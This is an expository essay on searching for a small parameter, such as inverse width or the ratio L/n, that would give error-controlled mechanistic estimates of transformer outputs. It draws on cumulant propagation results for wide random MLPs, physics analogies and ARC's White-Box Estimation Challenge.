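# Searching for a small parameter in trained transformers

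## What is a small parameter, and what makes an estimate controlled?

In mathematics and physics, a small parameter is a dimensionless quantity, well below one in the system under study, that lets us write an answer as a series in its powers. If ε is the small parameter, the series is c₀ + c₁ε + c₂ε² + …, and stopping after the second term should leave an error of about the size of ε². An approximation is controlled when a known power of a small parameter bounds its error, so that computing further terms improves it order by order. An approximation without such a bound is uncontrolled. It can still be very accurate, but nobody can tell from the approximation itself when it has gone wrong.

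Many approximate theories of neural networks exist, but few come with error bounds. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview by researchers who expect such a theory, acknowledges that theory still plays little part in everyday network training. It lists the limits of infinite width and infinite depth among the useful tools so far. Real networks are finite, so a limit helps with a particular network only if we also know how large the corrections are. We don't yet know whether a trained transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, has a small parameter that we could use to estimate these corrections.

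### Transformers and the quantity to estimate

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of n numbers and passes the T vectors of a context through L layers. The vector at each position is called the residual stream. Each part of a layer computes a function f of the stream x and adds the result back, so x becomes x + f(x).

Every layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For a given position, an attention head computes a score s for that position and each earlier one, then turns each score into a weight by dividing e^s by the sum of e^s over all these positions. The weights are positive and add up to one. The head's output is the weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. The second part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, treats each position separately. It multiplies the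 position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix. The units in the middle are called neurons, and their values are called activations. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into probabilities for the next token. In large models, the width n is in the thousands and the depth L is in the dozens.

Training starts from random weights. At each step the training program computes the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts a batch of text, and shifts every weight w by −η times the derivative of the loss with respect to w, where η is the learning rate. After many steps the weights are no longer random, and no simple formula describes them.

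The task is then to estimate the average of some output over a chosen distribution of inputs, with the weights fixed. The output could be, for example, whether the network gives a dangerous kind of answer. The obvious method is to run the network on N random inputs and take the mean. The error shrinks as 1/√N, so sampling is itself a controlled approximation, and it is hard to beat except on rare events, where it does badly. *Competing with sampling*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on this problem, gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it. Someone who knew of the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

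A mechanistic estimate is an estimate of the average deduced from the weights, without running the network on sampled inputs. ARC wants such estimates to do at least as well as sampling. But the 1/√N guarantee does not apply to them, so their error bounds need a separate justification.

### Cumulants, and a sum of 100 variables

Most mechanistic methods summarise the activations of a layer by a few statistics. The moments of a distribution are averages of products, such as E[X], E[X²] and E[XY]. Cumulants hold the same information in a different arrangement, in which each order records only what the lower orders leave out. The first cumulant is the mean. The second, for two variables, is the covariance:

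Cov[X, Y] = E[XY] − E[X] E[Y].

For a single variable with mean μ and variance σ², the third cumulant is E[(X − μ)³], which measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth is E[(X − μ)⁴] − 3σ⁴, which measures how heavy its tails are. In general, the k-th cumulant κₖ is the coefficient of tᵏ/k! in the expansion of log E[e^(tX)]. For a Gaussian, this logarithm is exactly μt + σ²t²/2, so every cumulant above order two is zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the higher cumulants of a network's activations to measure how far they are from Gaussian. It carries estimates of the cumulants forward from layer to layer, a method called cumulant propagation.

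Cumulants of independent variables add. If X has k-th cumulant κₖ and standard deviation σ, the sum of n independent copies of X has k-th cumulant nκₖ and standard deviation σ√n. Rescaled to unit variance, the sum has k-th cumulant (κₖ/σᵏ) n^(1−k/2), so the third cumulant shrinks as 1/√n and the fourth as 1/n. This makes 1/n a small parameter when n is large. A neuron in a network of width n sums about n terms from the layer below, so width is the first candidate people try.

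Suppose we want the probability that the sum of n = 100 independent exponential variables, each with mean 1, variance 1 and third cumulant 2, exceeds its mean of 100. The Gaussian approximation keeps only the first two cumulants and gives 0.5, by symmetry. The first correction uses the third cumulant and subtracts 1/(3√(2πn)), or 0.0133, which gives 0.4867 and matches the exact value to four decimal places. The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error of the Gaussian approximation in advance. The bound falls as 1/√n and is about 0.12 for this sum, roughly nine times the actual error.

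If we now add the same exponential variable C, drawn once, to each of the n terms, the new sum has mean 2n and variance n + n², nearly all of it from C. As n grows, the chance that the sum exceeds its mean tends to the chance that C exceeds 1, which is 1/e, or 0.3679.

| n | Independent terms: exact chance | Error of the Gaussian 0.5 | With a shared component: exact chance | Error of the Gaussian 0.5 |
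|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4867 | 0.0133 | 0.3697 | 0.1303 |
| 10,000 | 0.4987 | 0.0013 | 0.3679 | 0.1321 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4999 | 0.0001 | 0.3679 | 0.1321 |

The error no longer shrinks as n grows, because the rescaled third cumulant now tends to 2 instead of zero. With the new third cumulant, the first correction still gives 0.369 at n = 100, close to the true value of 0.370, but only by luck. The same corrected formula fails for the chance that the sum falls more than one standard deviation below its mean. It gives 0.159 at every n, while the true chance is about 0.035 at n = 100 and goes to zero as n grows.

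The shared component does not need to be large to do this. If C enters each term with a coefficient a, it contributes a²n² to the variance against n from the independent parts, and the two are equal when a = 1/√n. For n = 100 that means a correlation of about one percent between any two terms. For n = 10,000 it is one part in ten thousand, far too little to notice by looking at pairs. (Correlations of random sign would largely cancel in the sum. The damage comes from correlations that share a sign.)

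### The same distinction in physics

The standard example of a small parameter's success is the calculation of the electron's magnetic moment. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, gives the small excess of the moment over its simplest predicted value as a series in α/π, where α ≈ 1/137 measures the strength of the electric force. The first term, α/2π, is 0.001161, and the measured excess is 0.001160. Theorists have computed five terms, the last of which took 12,672 diagrams (Gabrielse and Venanzoni, *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments*, 2025). *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment* (2022) reports that theory and experiment agree to one part in 10¹². Disagreement between the two best measurements of α, which the theory takes as input, currently limits the comparison.

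No theorem bounds the error of this series. Physicists use the first omitted term as a guide to the error, which is a looser standard than Berry–Esseen. They also have good reason to think that the series diverges. In 1952 Freeman Dyson pointed out that if it converged for small positive α, it would also converge for small negative α, where like charges would attract. Empty space would then be unstable, because creating N pairs of particles takes energy proportional to N, but the attraction among them releases energy proportional to N², so large enough groups of pairs would form spontaneously. Dyson argued that a convergent series could not describe this instability, so the series cannot converge for positive α either.

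A divergent series of this kind becomes more accurate as the first terms are added, then less accurate as more are added. One example is 1 − x + 2x² − 6x³ + 24x⁴ − …, whose coefficients are factorials with alternating signs. It approximates the integral of e^(−t)/(1 + xt) over positive t, and the error is provably no larger than the first omitted term. At x = 0.1 the terms shrink until about the tenth, where they reach 0.0004, and no stopping point guarantees a smaller error. At x = 0.5 the terms have sizes 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.5, so the error bound never falls below 0.5 and the series is nearly useless.

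So the size of the parameter matters a great deal. For electrodynamics, Kolomeisky (2014), in *Optimal number of terms in QED series*, put the best stopping point at about 5,000 terms, where Dyson had estimated about 137. Both are far more terms than anyone will compute. Electrons in some materials obey nearly the same equations with a different strength of interaction. In certain semiconductors the parameter is about 0.11 and the best stopping point is about 80 terms. In a suspended sheet of graphene the parameter is about 0.5, and only the lowest few terms can help. For graphene on quartz it is about 1, and Kolomeisky calls the expansion useless. As a remedy for graphene, he mentions expanding in the number of electron species instead.

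Mean-field theory shows how wrong an estimate can be without a small parameter. *Mean field sequence* explains the method: each small component responds to the average of all the others, and the components together must produce that average. In the Ising model of a magnet, each site on a grid has a spin that points up or down and tends to align with its z neighbours. Mean-field theory replaces the neighbours with their average and predicts that the grid becomes magnetic below a temperature proportional to z. The true temperature is 75 percent of the predicted one on a cubic grid and 57 percent on a square grid. The theory also predicts that a one-dimensional chain becomes magnetic, but it never does at any temperature above zero.

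The equations are the same in all three cases. Mean-field theory drops the product of the fluctuations of neighbouring spins. These fluctuations average out when there are many neighbours, so 1/z can act as the small parameter, but they do not average out with only two or four. Dmitry and Lauren are hopeful about neural networks because each neuron connects to so many others. That is a reasonable ground for hope, but having many terms does not guarantee that fluctuations average out, as the sum with the shared variable C showed.

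### The presumption of independence

Mean-field theory replaces the average of a product by the product of the averages. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies this step in general. It proposes estimating E[XY] as E[X]E[Y] when we know nothing about how X and Y are related, and revising the estimate when we find a relation.

Their main example is prime numbers. A random number below N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/ln²N such pairs below N. The known corrections raise this by about 30 percent, mostly because x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime, and the corrected figure appears to agree with the counts. Assuming independence also gives N/ln²N for pairs x and x + 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. We therefore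 can't tell from the independence calculation alone whether its estimate is roughly right or badly wrong.

By the covariance formula, presuming independence for one product gives an error of exactly Cov[X, Y]. Without further knowledge, we can only bound the size of this error by σ_X σ_Y, the largest covariance possible for those standard deviations. In a long computation, we repeat the presumption at every step. Christiano and colleagues work through a small logical circuit with three random input bits, in which the last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does. Treating every gate as independent gives each earlier gate a 3/8 probability of outputting 1, and the last gate a probability of 30/64. But the two earlier gates share an input, and the true probability for the last gate is 2/8.

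Adding further facts one at a time can often repair the estimate, but progress isn't guaranteed. Suppose that A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and we want to estimate their sum. With no information, the estimate is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves it to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues think that even an ideal reasoner would face this problem. They also list six modest properties that a formal version of such reasoning should have, but know of no method that has them all. Their own attempt often produced probabilities below 0 or above 1. A follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This would rule out a bias that the estimator could have corrected, but it would not limit the size of the remaining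 errors.

The presumption is still often the right first step, and a small parameter can turn it into a controlled approximation by showing that the neglected covariances are small. The theory of gases shows how difficult that can be. Boltzmann derived his equation for a dilute gas in 1872 by assuming that particles about to collide are statistically independent, which *The Derivation of the Boltzmann Equation from Quantum Many-body Dynamics* (2023) calls the molecular chaos assumption. In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved the equation for hard spheres in the limit of vanishing diameter, but only for short times, because collisions create correlations that he could not keep track of for long. *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2024) extended the proof to times for as long as the equation has a smooth solution. I think it is fair to compare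 collisions with layers, because showing that independence nearly holds after one step is much easier than showing that it survives many.

### One network or an ensemble of networks

"The average output of a network" can mean a fixed-weight average, taken over inputs to one network, or an ensemble average, taken over random draws of the weights. Physicists call the first quenched and the second annealed. Wu and colleagues stress the difference because most of the theory of wide networks concerns the ensemble, whereas their algorithms take the weights of a particular network as input.

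The average over an ensemble of random networks can differ from the value for a single network by as much as that value itself. For example, if the last layer of an untrained MLP has random weights that are as likely to be positive as negative, the output averaged over the weights is exactly zero. But in any one such network, the last layer applies fixed weights to activations whose means are not zero, so the average output over inputs is typically of the same order as the spread of the outputs. The ensemble average is correct, but it is not a useful estimate of that network's average output. For other quantities, such as the mean squared activation across a wide layer, nearly every draw of the weights gives nearly the same value, so the ensemble average is a good estimate for each network too. Trained transformers add a further difficulty because gradient steps have moved their weights away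 from the distribution that the ensemble describes.

### Four tests for a candidate

A quantity has to pass four tests before it can control estimates of a trained transformer.

1. Is it small in real trained models? Graphene has the same kind of expansion as the electron in empty space, with a parameter too large for the expansion to be of much use.

2. Can anyone measure it? Width one can read off from the design of the network. A common correlation of one part in ten thousand is much harder to find, and in a layer of 10,000 neurons it is enough to double the variance of a sum.

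3. Does the error stay bounded through the layers? If each layer enlarges an error by 10 percent, then 50 layers enlarge it 117 times, and an error of 0.001 at the start becomes 0.12 at the end.

4. Can anyone compute the next order? Without it there is no way to check that the terms are still shrinking. The cost can be prohibitive: a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 1.7 × 10¹¹ distinct third-order cumulants, so a practical method has to find a shorter description of them or leave most of them out.

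## Does inverse width control estimates for an untrained network?

Inverse width does control estimates for a wide multilayer perceptron with random weights, if the depth is fixed and the error is averaged over networks. Wu and colleagues proved this in May 2026 for cumulant propagation in networks with polynomial activation functions.

Their network is simpler than the MLPs inside a transformer. The input, the output and each of the L hidden layers consist of n numbers. There are no bias terms, and no layer adds its input back to its output. The network computes

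M(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ g( W⁽ᴸ⁾ … g( W⁽²⁾ g( W⁽¹⁾x ) ) … ),

where each W is an n × n matrix and the activation function g acts on each number separately. In most of the experiments g is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix entries are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The 2 makes up for the values that the ReLU removes, so the activations keep about the same size from layer to layer. The inputs are n independent standard Gaussian numbers.

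The task is to estimate each output's average over inputs with the weights fixed, given the matrices. The score is the squared error averaged over draws of the matrices. To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² inputs. Each run takes about n² operations per layer, so at fixed depth the total number of operations grows as n²/ε². The ensemble average is zero here, and with one hidden ReLU layer, guessing zero is only about as accurate as taking the mean of two samples.

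### Carrying cumulants through a layer

Cumulant propagation starts from the cumulants of the input, which we know exactly. The mean is zero, the covariance matrix is the identity, and all higher cumulants are zero. The method then updates the cumulants at each operation of the network and keeps only those up to order K. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* uses "deduction" for a step that performs one piece of the computation exactly, and "projection" for a step that simplifies the result before it grows too large.

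Multiplying by a matrix W is simple and adds no new error. If the activations x have mean μ and covariance Σ, the pre-activations z = Wx have mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ. A cumulant of order r transforms in the same way, with r copies of W. This step takes most of the computation, about n^(r+1) operations for order r.

The activation function is harder because it mixes the orders. Wu and colleagues handle it with a Hermite expansion. The Hermite polynomials 1, x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and so on are uncorrelated with one another when x is a standard Gaussian. If z is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, we can write

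g(z) = Σₖ (1/k!) gₖ σᵏ Heₖ((z − μ)/σ),

where Heₖ is the polynomial of degree k and the coefficient gₖ is the average of the k-th derivative of g over that Gaussian. So g₀ is the mean activation and g₁ is the average slope. For the ReLU, g₀ = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ(t) is the chance that a standard Gaussian falls below t. The average slope is Φ(μ/σ), which is the chance that the neuron is active.

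The expansion makes covariances easy. Take two pre-activations that are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ. The average of the product of their Hermite polynomials is k!ρᵏ if both have degree k, and zero if the degrees differ. If we multiply the two expansions and average, we get

Cov[g(zᵢ), g(zⱼ)] = Σₖ (1/k!) gₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ gₖ⁽ʲ⁾ Cov[zᵢ, zⱼ]ᵏ, with k starting at 1.

Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derived this formula for general activation functions.

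After the first hidden layer the pre-activations are no longer exactly Gaussian, so their higher cumulants add further terms. The leading additional terms in the mean activation are g₃κ₃/6 and g₄κ₄/24. The κ₃ term is the same kind of correction that improved the Gaussian estimate for the sum of 100 exponential variables. Wu and colleagues give a general formula for the cumulants of g(z) at any order, and every term in it is a product of Hermite coefficients and cumulants of z. The method drops the terms that are too small to matter for the chosen K. It returns the mean at the last matrix.

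With K = 2, the whole procedure fits in a few lines:

1. Start with mean 0 and covariance equal to the identity matrix.
2. Multiply by the weights to get the mean and covariance of the pre-activations.
3. Treat each pre-activation as Gaussian, and compute the mean and variance of its activation from one-dimensional integrals.
4. For each pair of different neurons, multiply the covariance by the two average slopes, which is the k = 1 term of the formula above.
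5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each hidden layer, then multiply the mean by the last matrix.

### Why the terms shrink with width

For a ReLU whose inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance formula becomes

Cov = 0.25ρ + 0.0796ρ² + 0.0066ρ⁴ + …

The pre-activations of two different neurons typically have a correlation of about 1/√n, where n is the width, because two rows of random weights are nearly perpendicular. At n = 256 the correlation is about 0.06, and the three terms in the covariance are 0.0156, 0.0003 and 0.0000001. Keeping only the first term misses about 2 percent of the covariance, and this share shrinks as the network gets wider.

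These correlations are much larger than the common correlation of 1/n that was enough to double the variance of a sum, but they have little effect because their signs are random. The ρ² term is never negative, so on average each pair of ReLU neurons has a positive covariance of about 0.08/n. This covariance arises because some input vectors are slightly longer than others, and in a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles every activation. If the next layer added up the activations with equal weights, the covariance would raise the variance of the sum by nearly a quarter at every width. With random weights, most of this effect cancels, and what remains in the variance shrinks as 1/n. So the expansion depends on the randomness of the weights as well as on the number of neurons.

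Wu and colleagues turn this into a general bound by induction on the layers. The mean square of an rth-order pre-activation cumulant is at most of order n^(1−r), unless each neuron in it appears an even number of times, in which case the bound is n^(2−r). The variance of a single neuron, where r = 2 and the neuron appears twice, is therefore of order 1, while the covariance of two different neurons is of order 1/√n. The third and fourth cumulants of a single neuron are both of order 1/n. In a sum with equal weights, the third cumulant would shrink only as 1/√n, but the random signs reduce it by another factor of √n.

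Keeping cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order 1/n^K. For example, with K = 2 the method ignores the corrections from κ₃ and κ₄, so it gets each mean wrong by about 1/n, and the squared error is about 1/n².

### Two necessary repairs

The general method as described so far would fail, because it would also use the covariance formula for variances. A neuron has a correlation of 1 with itself, so the powers of ρ don't shrink. For the ReLU above, the first term gives a variance of 0.25 when the true value is 0.341, which is 27 percent too low at every width. Stopping at any later term also leaves an error that doesn't shrink as width grows.

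Wu and colleagues avoid this by expanding powers of the activation function too. The variance is the mean of g² minus the square of the mean of g, and both means are one-dimensional integrals that need no truncated series. The same device works at higher orders. For example, with gᵢ short for g(zᵢ),

κ[gᵢ, gᵢ, gⱼ] = κ[gᵢ², gⱼ] − 2 κ[gᵢ] κ[gᵢ, gⱼ].

Neuron i appears twice on the left, but no cumulant on the right contains the same neuron twice, so the terms that we cut from those cumulants' expansions do shrink with width. Wu and colleagues call cumulants such as κ[gᵢ², gⱼ] power cumulants. Step 3 of the K = 2 procedure already uses them when it computes each variance by an integral.

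The other repair applies when K is odd. Some cumulants of order K + 1 then have their neurons in pairs, and by the bound above their mean square can be as large as n^(1−K), n times the target of n^(−K). Carrying all of them would take too much computation. But the next random matrix mixes the neurons so thoroughly that only the total of these cumulants matters at this accuracy, so the method carries that total as one extra number. For K = 1 it amounts to the average variance of the activations. A method that kept only the means would have to assume a spread for each pre-activation, and the mean output of a ReLU depends on that spread.

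To test whether the repairs matter, Wu and colleagues removed both and ran the method on networks with four hidden layers. The error stopped falling with width, and the method could no longer compete with sampling. This happened even though the formulas were correct as formal series and the width was as large as before, because some of the terms left out of the version without repairs had no factor of 1/n.

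### What the theorems guarantee

Both theorems apply to networks with a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions, and weights drawn independently from a Gaussian with variance 2/n. The tolerance ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The first theorem gives an estimator with mean squared error O(ε²) and running time O(n²/ε²), the same running time as sampling. The second also requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n², and the running time then falls to O(n/ε²), a factor of n faster than sampling.

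The faster method stores the highest-order cumulants more compactly. For K = 3, it represents them by three matrices with n rows, each of which gains 6n columns at every layer. It multiplies each matrix by W and never builds the full table of cumulants. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, the matrices hold about 1.8 billion numbers for each layer passed so far, about one percent of the number of distinct third-order cumulants. However, the computation grows with the square of the depth, while the basic version's grows in proportion to depth.

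The table gives the cost in powers of n at fixed depth, for targets that are exact powers of 1/n.

| Target mean squared error | K | Sampling | Basic version | Factorized version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 1 | n³ | n² | n² |
| 1/n² | 2 | n⁴ | n³ | n³ |
| 1/n³ | 3 | n⁵ | n⁴ | n³ |
| 1/n⁴ | 4 | n⁶ | n⁵ | n⁴ |

The gains in the table are larger than the theorems guarantee because K has to be a whole number. A target slightly stricter than 1/n² requires K = 3. Sampling then takes barely more than n⁴ compute, the basic version takes n⁴, and only the factorized version still saves a factor of n. A target slightly stricter than 1/n requires K = 2, where factorizing saves no compute, which is why the second theorem needs the extra condition on ε.

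The other conditions leave larger gaps. The theorems don't specify how the constants depend on depth, and the error seems to grow with L/n rather than with 1/n alone. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also points out that a large-width limit gives no guarantee at any particular width.

The theorems assume polynomial activation functions, so they do not cover the ReLU networks used in most of the experiments. The formula for the cumulants of g(z) has finitely many terms for a polynomial but infinitely many for the ReLU, and Wu and colleagues do not expect the infinite series to converge at any fixed width. They do expect a fixed number of terms to become accurate as n grows, which is how physicists use the divergent series of quantum electrodynamics. A proof would have to control the Hermite coefficients for every neuron, and those of the ReLU become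 singular as a neuron's variance approaches zero. Wu and colleagues believe that the results extend to general activation functions, but so far the evidence for ReLU networks is experimental.

### How well it works at realistic widths

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks of width 4 to 256 with 2 to 12 hidden layers, for K from 1 to 4 and five random draws of the weights. They used 2³⁴ samples, about 17 billion, to find the true means. They divided the mean squared error by the variance of a single output, so sampling N inputs gives an error of exactly 1/N.

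In networks with four hidden layers, the error closely followed 1/n^K once n was large, as predicted. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized versions had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling for the same number of operations. Because the squared error of sampling is inversely proportional to the number of operations, sampling would need about 1,000 times as many to match them. With four hidden layers, this factor was around 10 to 100. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when K reached 4.

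The method did poorly in narrow networks, especially deep ones, and raising K sometimes made the estimate worse. In some of these cases the mean squared error was more than ten times the variance of a single output, so running the network once would have given a better estimate. As with graphene, the parameter here is too large for the next order to improve the estimate.

The results looked similar for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh. Wu and colleagues also tried a stronger baseline, quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws. It improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, far less than cumulant propagation did in the shallow networks.

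These comparisons all count arithmetic operations. When compared by running time, the method still won with two hidden layers but often lost in deeper networks. Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to their code, which spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, and expect better code to close most of the gap. The Alignment Research Center has since run an estimation contest on networks with 32 layers. Pepper (2026) entered a method, described in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, that carries cumulants with the help of a trained correction.

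### What was new

Most of the ingredients are older. In 1999 Frey and Hinton gave formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU with Gaussian input. In 2018 Gast and Roth passed means and variances through whole networks, but left out the covariances between neurons. Wright and colleagues added these covariances, assuming Gaussian pre-activations "to make the problem tractable" and appealing loosely to the central limit theorem. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) describes trained feed-forward networks as a sequence of maps between distributions, in which each nonlinearity transfers information between orders of correlation, but its implementation and error analysis use only means and covariances.

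Wu and colleagues extended the method to arbitrary order and bounded its error in powers of 1/n. Even at K = 2, where the calculation closely resembles the earlier ones, the bound turns a plausible but uncontrolled Gaussian assumption into a controlled approximation, at least for random weights and polynomial activation functions.

*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives closed formulas for the covariances after several activation functions, including ReLU and GELU, so the series does not need to be truncated. For a wide random network, using these formulas should barely change the estimate because, by the width bound, the terms after the first are smaller by a factor of about √n. The formulas could matter much more in networks whose neurons are strongly correlated.

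Kuang and Lin also prove an error bound in a different small parameter, the standard deviation s of the inputs. The error of their method is of order s⁴, while a linear approximation of the network generally has an error of order s². They measure the error by how wrong the average of a smooth function of the output can be. The bound applies to any fixed network with a smooth enough activation function, whether its weights are random or trained. But its constant depends on the weights and can grow with every layer, and s is small only if the inputs are slight variations on a single one. The bound is therefore better suited to studying noise around a given input than to averaging over varied text.

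Most of the theory of wide networks uses large width n to describe the ensemble of networks with random weights. In the limit of infinite width, the outputs for any fixed set of inputs are jointly Gaussian over random draws of the weights, so the random network is a Gaussian process. A recent example is *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025), which studies random networks whose outputs are nearly independent.

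### One network at a time

The theorems bound the mean squared error over random weights, so at most one network in a hundred can have a squared error more than 100 times the mean. For polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues also bound the averages of all higher powers of the error. The share of networks whose error exceeds n^(−K/2) by a factor of, say, n^0.1 therefore shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. So for most purposes, someone who draws a very wide network at random can trust the estimate.

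Someone who is handed a network has no such assurance. Sampling keeps its 1/√N guarantee for any network whose output has finite variance, however the designer chose the weights, but cumulant propagation relies on the weights being random. Christiano and colleagues, who introduced it for arithmetic circuits, found that it can give impossible probabilities and often gives a negative estimate for the average of a square.

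Kuang and Lin construct a small network for which the Gaussian approximation can be arbitrarily wrong. Its hidden neuron outputs 2 if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The final neuron outputs α if the hidden value exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise. Since the hidden value never exceeds 2, the output is always zero. But the hidden value has mean 1 and variance 1, and a Gaussian with that mean and variance exceeds 3 about 2.3 percent of the time. The estimated average output is therefore about 0.023α, which grows without limit as α increases. The fourth-cumulant correction only reduces this estimate to about 0.014α.

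This example has one neuron per layer, but we can build a network of any width with the same wrong estimate by filling each layer with copies of the same neuron and letting the next layer average them. Random weights are extremely unlikely to produce such copies. Running the network once, on any input, would have given the correct answer.

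## Does depth spoil the expansion in inverse width?

Depth spoils the expansion unless width grows along with it. In a fully connected network of width n with random weights, each layer adds a correction of order 1/n and later layers pass most of it on, so after L layers the total is of order L/n. For a network of width 1,000, this ratio is 0.01 with 10 layers and 1 with 1,000 layers, so the network counts as wide only in the first case.

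### How the corrections accumulate

We can calculate the effect exactly for the length of the activation vector. Take the ReLU network of the previous section, fix one input, and let q be the mean squared activation in some layer. The weights have variance 2/n, so the pre-activations in the next layer are independent Gaussians with variance 2q. After the ReLU, each squared activation has mean q and variance 5q². Averaging over n neurons, the next layer's q is the old q times a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. Each layer has its own weights, so these factors are independent, and after L layers

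E[q²] / E[q]² = (1 + 5/n)ᴸ = 1 + 5L/n + 25L(L − 1)/(2n²) + …

At fixed depth this is an expansion in 1/n, but the coefficient of 1/nᴷ grows as Lᴷ. The first few terms are therefore a good approximation only when L/n is small. At width 256, the variance of q divided by its squared mean is 0.08 after 4 layers and 0.86 after 32. At width 1,024, the ratio reaches 0.08 after 16 layers.

In *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, Seleznova (2026) traces the first results of this kind to a 2018 paper by Boris Hanin on how such fluctuations build up with depth. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book to which Hanin contributed, Roberts and Yaida developed a general perturbation theory that expands in L/n. They start from infinite width at fixed depth, where the theory is simple, and call the opposite limit, growing depth at fixed width, "hopelessly complicated".

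### Reusing one matrix

The calculation above needs fresh random weights in every layer. A recurrent network applies the same matrix W at every step, and there the expansion fails much sooner. Seleznova studied a linear network that starts from a vector x and computes Wᵗx after t steps. The entries of W are complex Gaussians with variance 1/n, which at infinite width keeps the average squared length constant. At finite width, after t = c√n steps, the average squared length has grown by a factor close to

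(2/c²) sinh(c²/2).

For n = 10,000, this is 1.04 after 100 steps, 1.8 after 200 and about 10 after 300. With a new matrix at each step, the average would not grow, and the fluctuations around it would become large only after about 10,000 steps.

The difference arises because multiplying repeatedly by the same W keeps reinforcing the directions it stretches most. The growth depends on t²/n, where t² is proportional to the number of pairs of steps, and every pair shares the same matrix. Infinite-width theory misses this difference because it gives the same answer for both kinds of network. Seleznova's proof covers linear networks, with a lower bound for real weights. In simulations, recurrent ReLU networks grew even faster than linear ones. An ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, but one that looped through the same layers many times would be closer to the recurrent case.

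### Beating sampling takes more than a small L/n

For the average output of one given network, Wu and colleagues conjecture that cumulant propagation has a squared error of at most

c_K (L/n)ᴷ

relative to the variance of a single output, where c_K depends only on K. They base this on a heuristic analysis. In their experiments at width 256, the error did grow roughly as Lᴷ in the deeper networks. The error of sampling does not grow with depth, and they believe that some mechanistic method could match this, but they have not found one.

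Adding an order to the expansion multiplies the conjectured bound by (c_{K+1}/c_K)(L/n), so it tightens the bound only while this product is below one. The constants c_K are unknown. If they grow with K, there is a best order at which to stop, and it is lower in networks with a larger L/n.

The conjecture also lets us work out when cumulant propagation should beat sampling. For K of at least 3, the factorized version takes about L²nᴷ operations, up to a constant. The same compute pays for about Lnᴷ⁻² runs of the network, so sampling would have a squared error of 1/(Lnᴷ⁻²). Dividing the conjectured error by this gives

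Lᴷ⁺¹/n².

For K = 3 this is L⁴/n², so the depth at which sampling becomes equally efficient grows only as √n. A similar calculation for K = 2 gives L²/n, and so the same √n scaling. For K = 4 the depth grows even more slowly, as n^0.4. A network can therefore have a small L/n and an accurate third-order estimate even when sampling would reach the same accuracy with less compute.

These formulas leave out constant factors, but they roughly fit the experiments at width 256. For K = 3, the ratio is 1/4,096 with two hidden layers, where Wu and colleagues found an advantage of about 1,000, and 1/256 with four, where they found an advantage of 10 to 100. For K = 4 with eight layers, the ratio is 1/2, and their method had just started to lose.

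### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since tested its methods in public on deeper networks. In May 2026, it opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests. Contestants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the mean activation of each neuron in the last layer, within a fixed number of operations. They are ranked by mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the allowed operations they use, or by 0.1 if that fraction is smaller, and lower scores are better. They may use any method, including sampling. In its announcement, ARC acknowledged that its own methods break down as depth grows, but it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

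| Round | Width n | Layers L | L/n | L⁴/n² | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 0.031 | 0.06 | Third-order cumulants with learned corrections did well |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 0.125 | 16 | Variants of sampling did best |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.016 | 0.06 | Third-order cumulants far ahead of sampling on the public leaderboard |

The organisers report in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling. According to participants' write-ups, several strong entries replaced random inputs with 66,048 evenly spread directions and saved compute by skipping neurons that were almost never active.

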